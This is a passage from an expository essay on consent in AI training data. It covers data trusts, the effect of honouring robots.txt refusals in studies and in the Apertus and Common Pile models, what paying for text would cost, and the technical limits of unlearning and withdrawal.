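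Collective decisions also override dissenters. If a forum's 10,000 members vote 60% to 40% to license their posts, 4,000 people will have their writing used against their will. A vote to refuse would override a mother who wanted her account of her son's rare disease in every model that a doctor might consult. Dissenters can leave a trust, but leaving may not remove data the trust has already shared. Delacroix and Lawrence also admit that nobody has settled how to separate one member's data from that of others who used the same device.

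A trust's licence is weaker evidence of its members' consent if membership is automatic. Delacroix and Lawrence expect few people to seek out a trust, so they consider assigning everyone else to a publicly funded default trust, with frequent reminders that they can move. They compare this to automatic enrolment in a pension and warn that it is paternalistic. A default trust would protect people who have never heard of data rights, but their membership would not show that they agreed to its licences.

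Defenders of Viljoen's approach can reply that individual choice overrides people too. When the sister posts or a stranger sells data, the brother bears some of the consequences without a vote. Democracies also restrict individual choices that harm others, for example by stopping a landowner from polluting a river that the neighbours drink from.

The answer depends on which group decides. Māori make up less than a fifth of New Zealand's population, so other New Zealanders could outvote them in a national vote on Māori recordings. Te Hiku's arrangement avoids this by leaving the decision to a smaller group with a closer connection to the recordings. But five northern tribes own Te Hiku, and a Māori speaker from elsewhere might want the best speech recognition, whichever company offers it.

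A workable division would let the group limit uses that harm people outside the transaction, such as identifying private individuals, and let each person refuse uses that the group allows. The sister's forum could vote to license its recipes, but any cook could still withhold hers, and no vote could release the story of the relapse without her brother's agreement. This division would still overrule people who want to share what the group forbids, and the developer would get less data than if a majority could sell everyone's.

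## What it costs to train without refused data, and to remove it afterwards

When website operators, authors and trusts refuse training, developers have less text to train on. Defenders of training without consent often argue that nobody could build a capable model if developers had to honor these refusals. Some researchers have tested this by removing the refused pages from the training data and measuring the effect on a model's performance. Others have trained models only on text that its owners had licensed for reuse.

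### Deleting the refused pages

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the "data compliance gap", the difference in performance between a model trained on everything and an otherwise identical model trained without refused pages. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a part of FineWeb selected for educational value. Many operators have added refusals since Common Crawl copied their pages, so Fan and colleagues checked each site's robots.txt as of January 2025 and deleted every page closed to the AI crawlers on their list. This removed 8% of the text.

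Fan and colleagues then trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 100 billion tokens each. On ten standard tests of knowledge and common sense, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the one trained without the refused pages averaged 42.8%. The largest difference on any single test was 5.3 points, in favour of the filtered model, which suggests that scores for such small models are noisy. The filtered model did worse on facts taken from tables and lists, and on false statements written to trick a model. They suspect this is because many newspapers refuse crawlers, as do many medical and scientific sites, which use a lot of tables.

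They also tried deleting 1,158 news publishers, whether or not the publishers had refused, which removed another 4% of the text. The average was 42.6%, and scores on political claims and on facts that change over time did not fall either.

One reason is that other sites republish news articles. Before filtering, 0.354% of the documents shared a long identical passage with a *New York Times* article, and 0.267% still did afterwards. The loss from honouring refusals is therefore small partly because many copies of the refused articles stayed in the training data. A developer who also removed the copies, using the kind of matching a registry needs, would probably lose more.

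Medicine was the clearest exception. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered text and trained it on another 100 billion that included refused pages from news, medical or science sites. The medical pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. The news and science pages made no consistent difference. The medical pages came from nine websites but contained about ten times as much text as the refused news pages, so quantity may explain part of the result.

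Fan and colleagues warn that larger models memorise more and might lose more. Refusals have also increased. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from sites that by August 2025 barred Common Crawl from the same pages. That figure comes from a sample of popular sites, so it isn't directly comparable with the 8%. The same study found no decline in the quality of newer crawls, and the share of FineWeb's text that counted as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

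### Apertus

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) applied this filter to a full-sized model. The model comes from a Swiss public project and has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. Its developers applied refusals as of January 2025 to crawls going back to 2013, which removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. They also left some tokens out of the training loss so that the model would not learn to recite documents word for word.

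For the filter, the developers checked the robots.txt files of only the million largest English domains and the million largest in other languages, so they may never have looked at a small forum's file. They treated a site without an available robots.txt as open. They also replaced email addresses, bank account numbers and network addresses with markers, but a post that gives a man's first name, town and employer would remain unchanged.

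| Model before chat training | Common sense and language, average of six tests | MMLU, a broad exam | INCLUDE, regional knowledge in 44 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 65.2% | 57.0% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7% | 71.9% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8% | 83.3% | 69.7% |

Apertus matches Meta's Llama on general language tests and trails it by about 11 points on MMLU. This gap doesn't measure the effect of leaving out refused data, because the models differ in many other ways. For example, 40% of Apertus's training text isn't in English. OLMo 2, whose developers also published their training data, did better than Apertus on MMLU with less than half as many parameters.

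By late 2026 the best commercial models were far ahead of Apertus. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, quotes an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses the model, who estimates that it was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. In July, CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre where the team trained Apertus, announced version 1.5 with image and audio understanding and better reasoning. One of the project's leaders said it was "not about competing with frontier models". Ibrahim reports that the new version narrowed the gap but still trails other downloadable models at multi-step tasks, such as comparing and booking flights.

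Artificialy's head of deep learning attributes a "slight quality gap" to the choice of data, while the engineer says that catching up would take more computing power and investment. Nobody has trained a model without refused pages on a leading company's budget, so the claim that the best models need those pages remains untested. Apertus, which the canton of Ticino uses to translate sensitive government documents, shows that a model can be useful without them.

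### Training only on open licences

Apertus's developers honoured refusals but still treated silence as permission. A stricter approach is to use only text that is in the public domain or that its owner has licensed for anyone to use, change and share. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of such text in *The Common Pile v0.1*, from 30 sources including research papers, code, government documents, old books, Wikipedia and the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, both called Comma.

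| Model | Tokens in training | Average on 11 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7% |
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4% |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3% |

Comma did as well as 2023 models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that a later 1.8-billion-parameter model, also trained on the Common Pile, did best among open models of its size. Comma was strong on academic knowledge and code but weak on common sense. On HellaSwag, a test of what is likely to happen next in an ordinary situation, it scored 62.6% against Llama 1's 76.2%. Kandpal and colleagues point to research linking this test to personal blogs, hobbies, tutorials and sport. The Common Pile has little of this writing, since people who write about ordinary life online rarely attach a licence to it.

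The supply of open text is also limited. After filtering, the Common Pile held about 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens at the four bytes per token that Comma's figures imply. Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens. Apertus, which honoured refusals, used 15 trillion tokens, more than 30 times the filtered collection. The argument that consent would cripple AI is therefore much stronger against an opt-in rule that relied on existing licences than against a duty to honour refusals. The supply of open text is growing, though, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

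An open licence may also be weaker evidence of consent than it looks, though it is still far better evidence than silence. Someone who answered a programming question on Stack Exchange in 2010 let anyone reuse the answer, probably without imagining a chatbot that could replace the site. Kandpal and colleagues accept that an open licence doesn't necessarily mean the owner had training in mind, but note that most such licences cover all media and formats, including those not yet invented. People who choose such a licence knowingly give very broad permission, as biobank donors do. Many licences also require reusers to credit the author, which raises the same tracing problem as paying royalties for a model's answers.

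The licence covers only copyright. The Common Pile includes 40 million pages of American court decisions, which describe the divorces, debts and illnesses of people who never agreed to have them used for training. An openly licensed collection could also include the story of the brother's relapse if his sister had published it under an open licence.

### Who drops out

When developers honour refusals, they lose some kinds of text more than others. In Fan and colleagues' data, the share of news and of science and technology fell, while the share of personal blogs rose. Lawenda cites a 2026 study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues in which 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer that started with equal numbers of both and dropped every site that bars an AI crawler would keep more than two misinformation sites for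 each reputable one. Quality filters can correct some of this imbalance, and Fan and colleagues' tests on political claims suggest that the harm was small in early 2025.

Smaller languages lost less than English when Apertus's developers applied the refusals, but they have less text to begin with. If one newspaper and one broadcaster publish most of what exists online in a language, a single refusal could halve the supply. An opt-in rule would hurt these languages even more. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025), the largest collection of openly licensed German text, contains 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources. That is about 1% of what Apertus used, even though German has roughly 100 million speakers. Some communities would accept this loss, as Te Hiku Media did when it refused to sell its Māori recordings.

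A model can also have gaps in specialist fields where most publishers refuse. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) studied the effect of withholding the data for a particular skill, which some developers do to keep models from learning dangerous things. In one experiment, they trained a chess model without letting it learn from replies to check. It picked up much of the skill from the rest of its data, but it fell further behind a model trained on all the data as both improved. When Marosi and Antal restored the missing data, the model needed less than 1% of the text a new model would have needed to learn the skill, or up to 7.5% counting a preparatory stage. A 7-billion-parameter model regained a programming language in the same way.

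If this holds for medicine, a developer can't fully replace a field's journals with other text, so the journals have something to sell. But the developer would need to license only a small sample, which one large publisher might supply. Other publishers would then gain little by refusing, unless they bargained together. Fan and colleagues' results are less favourable to the journals, because the gaps they measured shrank with longer training. They had removed only the sites that refused, and the rest of the web still covered the same subjects.

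### What paying for the text would cost

A developer who wants the refused text could offer to pay for it. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training data of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They kept the estimate deliberately low by assuming that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about a fifth of a cent per word. At this rate, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, but its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition.

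Even so, the data would cost more than the training for every model, usually 10 to 1,000 times as much. For eight of ten companies that had recently trained large models, the data would cost more than a tenth of annual revenue, and for three of them it would cost more than a full year's revenue.

At the same rate, the sister would earn $1.07 for her post if it ran to 500 words, and the 15 trillion tokens used to train Apertus would cost about $24 billion, assuming three quarters of a word per token. At the 3.5 cents a word that Anthropic paid in its book settlement, those tokens would cost nearly $400 billion.

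These sums are the cost of replacing the text, not the price a buyer would have to pay for it. The text already exists, its authors mostly wrote it for other reasons, and they can sell it to more than one developer. If 30 developers shared the $24 billion equally, each would owe $800 million, which only the richest could pay. Kandpal and Raffel acknowledge that compulsory payment could strengthen monopolies, and suggest royalties paid as a model earns money. They also acknowledge the objection that people owe nothing for what they learn from public pages.

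The estimate supports the Delhi judge's worry that licensing every source would make language models unviable, at least for universities and start-ups. It gives less support to that worry if developers pay only those who refuse. If refused pages make up 8% of the text, the bill for Apertus falls from $24 billion to about $1.9 billion at the same rate, though people who have refused would probably ask for more.

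### Why a finished model can't simply drop a text

All of this concerns text that a developer hasn't yet used. Suppose the sister agreed to training and changes her mind after the model is finished. The developer can delete her post from its files in seconds, but the model contains no copy to delete, only the tiny changes that the post made to billions of numbers. Every later document changed the same numbers again, starting from the values her post had left. Even if the developer had recorded the post's changes, subtracting them would not undo their effect on the later ones.

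The certain way to remove the post is to delete it and all its copies from the data, restart pretraining from scratch, and repeat every later stage. Kandpal and Raffel cite estimates of tens of millions of dollars for training GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, and forecasts of training runs that will cost a billion dollars. If a developer retrained a $100 million model once to satisfy 1,000 requests, each request would cost $100,000.

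Developers regularly train new models anyway, and if they can find the post, leaving it out of the next one costs almost nothing. Until then, people keep using the old model. A developer could reasonably promise to honour withdrawals from the next model onwards and to retire the old one by a set date. The person withdrawing would then know when the withdrawal takes effect, which most privacy policies don't specify.

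### Unlearning

Unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model without starting again. The developer chooses a forget set, such as the sister's post, and a retain set of other text. A common method is to train the model a little further so as to minimise:

−(error on the forget set) + λ × (error on the retain set)

The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so the model gets worse at predicting the post. The second term keeps it good at everything else, and λ sets the weight of that term. Too much reversal damages the model's language in general, so later methods limit it. Other methods scramble the model's internal response to the forgotten subject.

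Researchers need to know that a model learned something before they can test whether it has forgotten it. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) describes a common solution, which is to train the model on new facts and then try to remove them. TOFU, a widely used test, does this with biographies of invented authors. But the extra training changes the model's existing knowledge, and facts added on purpose may be easier to isolate than a post the model saw once among billions of documents. Another benchmark, MUSE, uses Harry Potter books and news articles, and checks whether the model can still recite the text and whether it retains the content.

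Many methods pass these tests and fail harder ones. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) objects that standard tests use plain questions, while a model that seems to have forgotten something may still reveal it if someone rephrases the question or asks the model to play a role. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) explains that the extra training may change how a model retrieves a fact without removing the fact. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) recovered supposedly forgotten private information from the scores a model gives each possible next word, without retraining the model or looking inside it. Anyone who has downloaded a model can read those scores.

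The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that selective forgetting is possible, but that most methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness, and that guaranteeing it remains an open problem. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds that tests of the model alone can't establish removal when a chatbot also has search, memory and other tools. If the sister's post is still on the forum, a chatbot may find it through search even after the model has forgotten it.

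Unlearning may still be worth doing for the brother. He mainly wants to keep strangers from getting the story by asking about him, and making that difficult is much better than nothing. But he would have to tell the developer which story to suppress, and a determined person might still recover it. For most forum posts there is little to suppress, since models can reproduce only a small part of their training data. The people who wrote them object to a company using their writing at all, and suppressing a few sentences doesn't address that.

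### Contributions that can be switched off

Developers can also plan for withdrawal before training. FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, keeps each data owner's contribution in a separate part of the model. The institute first trains a shared model on public data. An owner, such as a hospital or a publisher, downloads it and uses its own computers and data to train an additional module, called an expert. The owner sends back only the expert, not the data. The finished model combines the experts, weighting each according to the text being processed. If an owner withdraws, whoever runs the model can leave out that owner's expert and keep using the rest without retraining.

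With three experts active, FlexOlmo needs 2.5 times as much computation per answer as an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, according to *FlexOlmo* (2025). An expert can also leak its training data. When the researchers gave the model the openings of documents from the mathematics data and asked it to continue, they could extract 0.7% of the documents. They consider this acceptable for many data owners but recommend training with formal privacy guarantees for sensitive data.

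The design suits organisations with enough text to train an expert, and one person's posts are far too few. The forum company could train an expert on its archive and remove the sister's post by retraining only that expert, which would take a small fraction of the computation needed to retrain a whole model. Her brother would again depend on the company. Scraped pages would normally go into the shared model's public data, which cannot be switched off.

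| Kind of withdrawal | Possible today? | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a text out of the next model | Yes, where the developer can find the copies | A search of the data, and a wait while the old model stays in use |
| Retraining the current model without it | Yes | The whole cost of training, tens of millions of dollars or more for a large model |
| Unlearning | Partly, with no guarantee | Little computing, but some damage to other abilities |
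| Blocking answers about a person | Yes, though rephrased questions may get through | Little money, but the developer must keep the person's details |
| Switching off an owner's expert | Yes, if the developer built the model that way | More computing for every answer |
| Recalling a model that people have downloaded | No | None that would work |

People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026. Because the model is open, outsiders can check which refusals its developers honoured, but a site that refuses now can affect only future versions.
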